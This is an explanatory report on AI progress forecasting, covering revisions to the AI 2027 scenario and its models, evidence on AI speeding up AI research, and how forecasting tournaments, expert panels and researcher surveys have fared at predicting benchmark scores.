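*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes an AI company that automates coding in early 2027 and builds superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything, by the end of that year. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, explained in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that this timeline matched lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the writing began. By publication Kokotajlo's median had moved later, though everyone on the team still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years. Readers often mistake the title for the authors' median forecast. Forecasts of this kind have a long tail, so a forecaster may think 2027 more likely than any other single year and still expect the event to come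 later.

Even people who worked on the forecast disagreed widely. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote its timelines section, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected.

In the scenario, AI steadily speeds up the research of the company that builds it. By the end of 2026, AI software improves 1.9 times as fast as it would without AI's help, and the better AI then speeds up research further. Davidson's 2023 update added a similar feedback loop to Biological Anchors, and that alone moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

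AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the successor to the *AI 2027* models, divides AI progress into three stages. In the first, AI becomes an Automated Coder, so good at coding that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the second, AI acquires research taste, the judgement to choose promising experiments and interpret their results. The third stage, the intelligence explosion, begins once AI can do all of AI research, and each advance may then speed up further research.

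The date of the first milestone depends mostly on how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The original estimate of this came from METR's time horizons and a judgment about what horizon such a coder would have. Later progress depends on how fast research taste improves and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The usual parameter for how quickly ideas become harder to find is *r*, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. An *r* of 2 means that each doubling of total research effort doubles efficiency twice.

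Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. In the simplest version of the model, each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last, so progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. If *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes three months, the next takes about two, and the whole infinite series would take about ten months, though physical limits would stop it at some point. If *r* is 0.5, the doublings take three months, then six, then twelve.

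Estimates of *r* aren't precise enough to say with confidence whether it is above or below 1. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, identifies one source of error: some new methods help more in larger training runs, so part of the measured efficiency gain comes from the growth in computing. In his hypothetical example, a company's 2026 methods look 3.3 times as efficient as its 2025 methods at the size of the 2026 run, but only 2.5 times at the smaller size of the 2025 run. On a logarithmic scale, the gain shrinks by about a quarter, which would reduce an estimated *r* of 1.2 to 0.9. Davidson expects the error to be small in practice, given how he thinks AI companies measure progress, but he wants them to publish the data that would settle the question.

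### Later, then sooner

Revisions have moved the forecast dates both earlier and later. The milestones in the table differ, and a superhuman AI researcher is harder to build than an automated coder because the company would have to prefer it to the best human researchers in the world. The last row therefore understates how far the dates moved.

| Time of forecast | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
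| April 2025, scenario | Superhuman coder | March 2027 |
| February 2026, Kokotajlo | Full automation of coding | 2029 |
| February 2026, Lifland | Full automation of coding | Early 2030s |
| August 2026, Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50 percent chance before 2029 |
| November 2026, all authors | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |

The December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model had. A large part of the change came from lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before it can fully automate coding. After *AI 2027* came out, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. The AI Futures Project says the scenario's starting estimate of the speedup was too high because this result wasn't yet available.

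Two months later, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures was running at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion predicted.

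The scenario's takeoff begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the same progress would take 32 months, which moves the start to December 2027. But the 65 percent depends on averaging the predictions by category, which was done because nearly half of them concerned computing. Without that step, the median pace was 84 percent, which gives May 2027. The result for METR's time horizon was even more ambiguous. It was growing at 1.04 times the rate in a typical April 2025 model run that reached superhuman coding in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the rate of the published curve. The two comparisons differ because the published graph contained an error.

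None of these subtleties reached a wide audience. In April, Observer (2026) reported to business readers that progress had been two-thirds as fast as expected and that the authors now expected AGI between 2029 and 2032.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their reliance on time horizons had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they estimated how long uplift minus 1 takes to double. In a hypothetical case, uplift would rise from 1.5 to 2 to 3 to 5 at equal intervals. Their forecast dates became only slightly earlier.

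The estimates changed a great deal in November. After its study inside Anthropic, METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the near-doubling in the company's pace. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. *AI 2027* had looked too fast in February and now looked too slow, though the November comparison covers only one variable at one company.

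The new dates come from several methods. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line, with no further help from automation, gives a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Extrapolating the uplift reported by Anthropic's staff gives mid-2028. Another method was to run the full model with many parameter values and keep only the runs that showed a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. The median date in those runs was February 2027.

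That last figure is less reliable than its precision suggests. Filtering is sound if the model's structure is right and some of its parameters were wrong. But if fewer than 4 percent of the runs in the most aggressive version matched reality, the structure may be wrong too, and the surviving runs may match for the wrong reasons. When the researchers also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later. They looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

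### Objections to the 2027 date

METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3, with a central figure of 1.9. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, its contribution is about 1.7 at the central figure (0.8 × 0.9 + 1), 1.24 at the low end and 2.6 at the high end. The filtered date assumes the central figure.

Whether AI caused Anthropic's acceleration is also open to dispute. In November 2026 the blogger nostalgebraist noted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's rate of progress on the ECI had roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI coding agents for that, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025. Perhaps the same training method reached Anthropic later, in which case its acceleration was a one-time change that doesn't require a feedback loop to explain. The straight-line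 forecast partly avoids this objection because it depends only on the faster pace, not on what caused it. But it still assumes that the pace will last, based on about a year of data from one company.

Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks, which bears directly on whether the speed-up can continue. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the redactions leave the most consequential input to the new dates resting on METR's judgement.

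Mowshowitz instead complains that forecasters reacted too late and then too strongly. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, so much of the news was already public. In thezvi, he asks whether forecasters are really "this sensitive to the exact set of points" on one graph. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. Lifland's median, by contrast, moved from about 2030 to 2027.

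The *AI 2027* team accepts that its modelling may contain errors, but thinks these are very unlikely to change the overall conclusion. The team has argued that a detailed scenario lets them measure how far reality departs from it and adjust. This works best when the measurements are frequent and public. *AI 2027* was first graded after ten months, while it took about five years for anyone to thoroughly grade the efficiency figure in Biological Anchors.

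## How well did forecasting tournaments predict AI test scores?

Four exercises have tested predictions of AI benchmark scores. The forecasts in the first were very poor, and those in the most recent were fairly good. Every question in these exercises was scored, so unremarkable forecasts count as much as the famous failures.

### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, paid for a contest on Hypermind, a platform whose forecasters earn money for accurate predictions. Between 60 and 70 forecasters predicted the highest score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. MATH, which Steinhardt's research group had released, consists of competition problems for strong high-school students. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The other two measured video recognition and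 robustness, which is how accurately an image classifier labels pictures altered to fool it.

The best MATH score at the time was 6.9 percent. According to Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters expected about 13 percent by June 2022 and thought anything above 20 percent extremely unlikely. The actual best score was 50.3 percent. On MMLU they expected 57 percent, and the best score was 68 percent. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90 percent ranges. The video forecast was two points too low, and the robustness forecast was too high, at 70.4 percent against an actual 66.6 percent. Three of the four benchmark forecasts for 2022 were therefore too low and one was too high, though people often cite the contest as proof that forecasters underestimate AI.

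The MATH error looks even worse when measured in months. The forecasters expected 31 percent in June 2024 and 52 percent in June 2025, which implies a score of 50.3 percent around the end of May 2025. A model reached that score 35 months earlier.

The size of the error in points was partly luck, however. Google published the 50.3 percent result, from a model called Minerva, on the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7 percent. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the signed error on MATH would have been about −6 points instead of +38, and the forecasters would have seemed slightly too optimistic. They did underestimate progress, since their forecasts for later years would still have been far too low. But when scores on a benchmark move in jumps, results from a single deadline can be very misleading.

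The forecasters may not have tried hard, because the prize pool was $5,000 per benchmark, or roughly $20 per person per question. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range they could enter. As a partial check, Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, for a separate MATH forecast without that limit. They gave only about a 25 percent chance that the best score would be above 50.3 percent even in 2026. Steinhardt had done no better himself. In 2021 he was surprised by how much progress the Hypermind forecasters expected.

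### A better second round

In July 2022, after an hour's discussion with his research group, Steinhardt published his own predictions for June 2023 in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. For MMLU, he started from what existing models could do. DeepMind's Chinchilla held the record at 67.5 percent. Minerva was about 20 points better than Chinchilla on the science and mathematics questions, which make up a third of the test, so a model with the strengths of both would score about 74 percent. He allowed for further improvements and predicted roughly 83 percent. The Hypermind median at the time was 72.5 percent, lower than his estimate for the two existing models combined.

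GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent on MMLU, and the best MATH score was 69.6 percent. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reported that both results fell comfortably within his ranges, with MMLU at the 66th percentile of his forecast and MATH at the 41st. He judged that the Metaculus crowd had done slightly better. The Hypermind forecasters did reasonably well on MATH, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their range. Reviewing his reasoning, Steinhardt found that he had foreseen most of the sources of improvement on MATH but had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data.

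Steinhardt took this as a sign that experts can forecast well when they write down numbers and have some incentive to be correct. The evidence is thin, because it comes from two questions and he was grading himself. Whether a forecast turns out too high or too low also depends on the question's rules. On Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the median forecast for June 2023 was 76.3 percent, nearly seven points too high. But the paper that set the 69.6 percent record also described a method that added about ten points, which didn't count because it used forbidden training data. Under a looser rule, the outcome would have been close to 80 percent and the same forecast would have been too low.

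Forecasts of the best MATH score eventually became almost perfect. On Barnett's (2021) question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, the Metaculus community's final forecast was 95 percent and the result was 94.8. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the question stayed open for three years, until the day it resolved, and by the end forecasters could get most of the answer from published results.

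### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

Hypermind's contest was mostly about benchmarks. In 2019 the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy had commissioned a much broader set of 111 questions, with horizons from six months to more than six years. Metaculus ran them as a tournament with prize money. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023.

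For each question, Prieto calculated the outcome's percentile in Metaculus' forecast distribution. These percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100 if the forecasts are unbiased, but too many will be near 100 if forecasters underestimate progress. Pooling all 69 questions, Prieto found no evidence of bias.

When he separated the questions by type, he found that the pooled result had averaged errors in opposite directions. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers on AI topics. They had also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but that error was small enough to be consistent with no bias.

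Prieto considers whether AI improves faster on tests than in its effects on the world, but doubts that some of the other questions were about AI progress at all. The computing questions included the combined power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. Most of these run numerical simulations, and some of the best have no graphics processors, the chips developers use to train AI. The number of papers published in six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Most of the questions resolved before ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out or very soon after, so we can't tell from this tournament how well forecasters did in the years that followed.

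The forecasts were inaccurate overall. Prieto used a logarithmic score, where higher is better and spreading probability evenly over the whole permitted range earns zero. The average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved Metaculus questions with numerical answers, and about 30 percent of the forecasts scored below zero. When forecasters were too optimistic, they tended to be far too optimistic. Outcomes were more likely to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th, whereas good calibration would make the 10th-to-50th range four times as likely.

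### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, mainly to study threats to humanity's survival. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in groups of only superforecasters or only experts, and finally in mixed groups. The organisers rewarded accuracy and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Because some questions won't resolve for decades, they also used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will answer.

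By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI did better than participants expected on all three benchmarks among them, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test of reading comprehension on long texts). The largest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Their Brier scores would be 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1. Across the three benchmarks and the Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

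In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55 percent, although Minerva had already reached 50.3 percent in June 2022. Steinhardt attributes the low forecast to their not having taken Minerva's result into account. They later raised their forecasts substantially. At least one participant cited the Hypermind results as a warning not to underestimate progress again, but the group still underestimated it.

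A participant in both Hypermind and the XPT commented on Steinhardt's post that he had skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did. If others with inside knowledge did the same, the forecasts left out the best-informed people.

Experts' forecasts about AI were more accurate than superforecasters', but this may reflect optimism as much as knowledge. Experts were also more optimistic about climate technology, where they were less accurate than superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Across all the resolved questions in their fields, experts were about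 as accurate as superforecasters.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two naive baselines, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was considerably better, but it did not beat trend extrapolation either. These comparisons cover all 38 questions, many of them about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, for which "no change" is a very good forecast. They don't show that "no change" would have been a good forecast of AI test scores. The participants did much better than a sample of educated members of the public.

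Discussion between the groups didn't always help. Planned Obsolescence reported in 2023 that both groups expected the most expensive AI training run of 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million, while Ajeya Cotra expected one to pass $1 billion by 2025. A reader who had checked the full report commented on the post that the experts had started with much higher estimates and lowered them after discussion. Forecasters in the Metaculus tournament, by contrast, overestimated computing power, but they were predicting the total power of the world's supercomputers, which has far less to do with AI than spending on the largest training run does.

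Such errors matter more over longer periods. When the Forecasting Research Institute put the superforecasters' estimates of hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency into Cotra's Biological Anchors model, the median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2090.

The tournament's results also don't show whose long-range views to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about existential risk. But *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a study of whether scientific progress is worth its dangers, treats the XPT forecasts as the "gold standard" for estimating the risk of biological catastrophes, though it acknowledges that they may be wrong.

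The XPT participants' error on QuALITY wasn't universal either. For the harder part of that test, the median forecast on Metaculus' *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* (2022) was 80.6 percent by January 2025. The actual best score was 69.7 percent, so the median of the 36 forecasters was about 11 points too high.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI developments, invited people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 respondents. The AI Digest had recruited most of them through its newsletter and posts on X, and they competed for places on a public leaderboard. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers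 by 2030, so the group already expected rapid progress.

Their median forecasts for benchmarks were much more accurate than those of the Hypermind contestants. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems where a score of 1 matches human experts, they predicted 1.1 and the outcome was 1.13. On FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, they predicted 40 percent and the outcome was 40.7. They were seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified and almost 13 too low on OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks such as duplicating slides. Their largest error was on Cybench, a set of problems from professional cybersecurity competitions, where they predicted 62 percent and the best model scored 82.

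If scores rose steadily during the year, they passed the forecast level five or six months early on Cybench and about three months early on OSWorld. The OSWorld estimate is less certain because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the starting and final scores come from largely different tests.

Some of the close results are also less exact than they look. The RE-Bench outcome was based only on Gemini 3 Pro's score on five of the seven tasks, and an untested model might have done better. For FrontierMath, OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best reported score from 2 percent to about 24 percent. Epoch AI found that the median forecast made before the announcement was around 30 percent below the eventual result, and the median made afterwards was around 10 percent too high. The overall median fell between these two errors.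 The 24 percent was OpenAI's own figure. Epoch AI's measurements decided the question, and its highest score for o3 was 18.7 percent.

The respondents' ranges were about as wide as they should have been. For each benchmark, between 127 and 149 people gave a range they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the outcome, and on average 81 percent of these ranges did. The share was lowest for Cybench, at 70 percent.

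Forecasts about the wider world were less accurate. Respondents expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. One cause was that the survey gave their starting revenue as $4.7 billion, which relied on an outdated OpenAI figure from August 2024. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were at about $6.4 billion. An up-to-date figure wouldn't have been enough to correct the forecasts, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

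In contrast, they overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. They expected 2 percent, and about 0.6 percent did.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. Respondents gave a 60 percent chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65 percent for autonomy, and both ratings went up. They gave only a 30 percent chance for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but that rating went up too. OpenAI removed the persuasion category, so the question about it could not be resolved.

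### Why the 2025 forecasts were closer

The short horizon may not fully explain the result. The Hypermind forecasters made their 38-point error on MATH less than eleven months ahead, and Prieto found that Metaculus' forecasts were no less accurate on questions with longer horizons. Still, a year leaves less time for surprises than a decade. A short horizon also limits how large the lag can be, because a capability forecast for a year from now can arrive at most a year early. Sarma and colleagues call for more tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away.

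A fairer comparison divides the time AI took to reach a score by the time forecasters expected it to take. The Hypermind forecasters' curve implied that reaching 50.3 percent on MATH would take about 45 months, but it took ten and a half, less than a quarter as long. Even on Cybench, where the AI Digest survey did worst, AI took a little over half the expected year to reach the forecast score. So the forecasts for 2025 were better even after accounting for their shorter horizon.

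Visible trends probably made a larger difference. In August 2021, researchers had tried only a few models on MATH, and all of them did badly, so forecasters had almost no trend to extend. By the end of 2024, AI companies were regularly publishing scores on tests such as SWE-bench Verified. AI Futures Project counts 413 respondents on the leaderboard, 275 of whom forecast after the o3 announcement, so two-thirds knew about a large jump in scores before they answered. Cybench also fits this explanation. Some respondents who gave their reasons argued from how hard the test seemed instead of extending past scores, and many thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on a test of hacking ability.

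It is harder to tell how much the respondents' interest in AI helped, because the survey had no comparison group of people who don't follow AI. Such people might well have given lower forecasts, and even the respondents' forecasts were too low by an average of 6.5 points on the four benchmarks scored in percentages. The respondents followed the field closely enough to answer a long survey when the only reward was a place on a leaderboard. Among them, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the benchmarks no more accurately than those who expected it later.

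Forecasting well one year also did not guarantee forecasting well the next. Cotra came third in this survey, but her software forecasts for 2026 soon looked much too conservative.

The table covers the individual questions from three of the exercises. It omits the Metaculus tournament, for which Prieto reports bias by category. For the AI questions in the XPT, the forecasts are the probabilities that superforecasters and experts, in that order, gave to what happened. "Too slow" means forecasters expected less progress or growth than occurred.

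| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hypermind, for June 2022** | | | |
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too slow |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | Too slow |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | Slightly too slow |
| Robustness | 70.4% | 66.6% | Too fast |
| **Hypermind, for June 2023 (median in July 2022)** | | | |
| MATH | 64.1% | 69.6% | Too slow |
| MMLU | 72.5% | 86.4% | Too slow |
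| **XPT** | | | |
| MATH | 9.3% / 21.4% chance | Happened | Too slow |
| MMLU | 7.2% / 25% chance | Happened | Too slow |
| QuALITY | 20.1% / 43.5% chance | Happened | Too slow |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% / 8.6% chance | Happened | Too slow |
| Cost of green hydrogen, 2024 | $4.50 / $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg | Too fast |
| Carbon captured from air, 2024 | 0.32 / 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes | Too fast |
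| **AI Digest, for the end of 2025** | | | |
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | About 0.6% | Too fast |

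## How have expert panels and researcher surveys held up?

A government that wants advice on AI is more likely to ask a prominent computer scientist or economist than one of the forecasting enthusiasts who enter tournaments. Two long-running projects record what such experts expect. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has questioned the same experts roughly once a month since June 2025. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) has polled researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times, most recently in December 2024. Both groups underestimated progress in mathematics, and LEAP's experts have so far mostly underestimated test scores as well. Some of these misses are less clear than they appear from the headline numbers.

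### Who sits on LEAP

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a panel of 339 experts: 119 who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 who work in the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions, so the organisers can compare the groups.

Each survey, or wave, has five or six questions. For a quantity such as a test score, panelists usually give a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile, and they explain their reasoning in writing. Experts receive $2,000 a year for taking part, and accurate forecasts can win prizes. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a wave, or about eight minutes per question, while the median superforecaster spends 90 minutes on a wave.

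The respondents weren't representative of the people invited. People with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many worry about AI risk, were 14 percent of the invitees but 28 percent of the respondents. Employees of the top AI labs were 18 percent of the invitees but 8 percent of the respondents. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for this, and the main results barely changed. But several panelists skip questions because they have inside information, and weighting can't replace their missing answers.

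### Forecasting what the panel will believe

Some LEAP questions have no outside source to settle them, so panelists predict what the panel itself will say later. In the first wave, they read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each description in December 2030. For rapid progress, the average expert's answer was 23 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress.

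A predicted share of votes isn't a probability. One expert may be certain that 23 percent of the panel will choose "rapid", while another sees a 23 percent chance that everyone will and a 77 percent chance that no one will. Both answer 23, but the first is sure that "rapid" will not win a majority. Readers objected that the LEAP announcement reported predicted shares as probabilities, and the blogger titotal published a detailed explanation of the error. The Forecasting Research Institute then revised its report.

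The April 2026 AGI question avoids this ambiguity because panelists estimate the probability that more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists. Their answers are still forecasts of opinion. If panelists are slow to recognise AGI, it could arrive years before their median of 2050, even if that date correctly predicts when most of them will agree.

Each scenario also combines abilities that may arrive at very different times. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. METR's November 2026 report already put the 50 percent time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours, although its tasks are tidier than freelance work. But the slow scenario also includes household robots that can load a dishwasher with occasional human guidance. A panelist in 2030 who sees fast progress in software and slow progress in robotics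 will have to decide which matters more.

### LEAP's first results

The table gives the median expert's forecasts on questions that already have at least a partial answer.

| Question | Time of survey | Median expert forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Summer 2025 | 31% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | Summer 2025 | 55% | 94% by September 2026, on corrected problems |
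| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | Summer 2025 | 75% | As above |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI, end of 2025 | Autumn 2025 | About 4% | 5.7% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | November–December 2025 | 14% | At least 33% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2030 | November–December 2025 | 33% | At least 33% |
| 80 percent time horizon, end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

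The forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, became outdated fastest. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the score that the median expert had expected for 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader commented on the post that the test had only 15 problems. The four best models at the time of the question had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A forecast of 14 percent amounts to about two problems, three fewer than GPT-5.2 solved. With so few problems, five correct answers are consistent with an underlying success rate of about 15 to 58 percent. The problems also change over time and only the best score counts, so one easy set would permanently raise the result. The experts' forecasts were probably too low, but this test can't measure by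 how much.

FrontierMath has about 300 problems in the tiers LEAP asked about, so luck matters less. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a best score of 40.7 percent at the end of 2025. That was ten points above the experts' median forecast but just below the median expert's 75th percentile of 41.3 percent. Respondents to the AI Digest survey had made closer forecasts half a year earlier. Many of them had seen the score OpenAI announced for o3, while LEAP gave its panelists a lower starting point of 19 percent, the best score Epoch AI had measured.

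The longer-range forecasts were much less accurate. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87 percent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. That beat the experts' median forecast for 2030 by 12 points, four and a half years early.

The result is less certain under LEAP's own rules, however. That month Epoch AI corrected or removed 42 percent of the problems because they contained errors, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. LEAP's forecasts are about the original problems, and the institute is supposed to commission a run on the old version if the test changes. If every error had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored only about 57 percent on that version. Some errors were probably harmless, so the real maximum was higher, but faulty problems could still keep the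 official result below 75 percent. The experts' 2030 forecast would then look too high.

Judging by its time-horizon forecasts, the panel expected growth to continue at the pace METR measured for 2019 to 2025, one doubling every 207 days. The best 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. It would reach 3.5 hours by the end of the year at that pace, or 5.9 hours if it doubled every 129 days. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the growth expected for 2026 had already happened.

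The same experts expected progress to slow sharply afterwards. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the 80 percent horizon would reach eight hours, and the median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. But going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only 1.2 doublings, which would happen by around September 2027 at the pace implied by the experts' forecast for 2026.

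The forecast for work hours was wrong for a different reason. Panelists saw a baseline of 2 percent, taken from an early draft of a study of AI use at work, and expected about 4 percent by the end of 2025. A later draft put the baseline at roughly 4.1 percent. If the panelists had seen that figure and still expected the share to double, they would have forecast about 8 percent, which is too high. They seem to have overestimated how fast AI use was growing and underestimated how common it already was.

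Only two of the deadlines in the table have passed, so it includes results that came earlier than forecast but leaves out forecasts that may still prove too high. For example, the median expert expects driverless cars to provide 7 percent of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, up from about 0.3 percent in late 2024, and nobody can score that forecast until 2028. LEAP's early record will therefore look more one-sided than its final record.

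The panel's views have changed only slightly so far. In the first wave and again nine months later, panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where level 7 is comparable to credit cards, level 8 to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. It is impossible to tell whether these changes were too small, because nobody can score the question.

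### Four surveys of AI researchers

The ESPAI surveys began in 2016 with 352 respondents. In 2016 and 2022 the organisers invited authors from two major machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 they invited authors from six venues and received about four times as many responses as in 2022. Unlike LEAP panelists, respondents get no reward for accuracy. The 2016 respondents had less experience and fewer citations than average, and Murphy and colleagues note that such researchers tended to expect human-level AI sooner. If so, the survey's dates were earlier than the field as a whole would have given.

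The published dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts fit a curve to each person's pairs and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. When opinion is polarised, a small change in the answers can move the combined median a long way. Suppose three of five researchers are sure that a milestone will arrive by 2040, and the other two are sure that it won't arrive before 2100. The average of their curves reaches 60 percent by 2040, so the median date is 2040 or earlier. If one of the three switches to the later view, the average stays at or below 40 percent until 2100, and the median date becomes 2100 or later.

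In surveys of AI researchers, the median forecast for when machines will outperform humans at every task barely changed between 2016 and 2022, from about 2061 to 2060, but fell to 2047 in 2023. The median for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and ChatGPT came out in the same period. The surveys don't follow the same people, so a change in the venues they sampled may account for some of the shift. A shift of 13 years in one year suggests that the earlier answers rested on weak evidence, but it can't show that they were wrong, because neither milestone has arrived.

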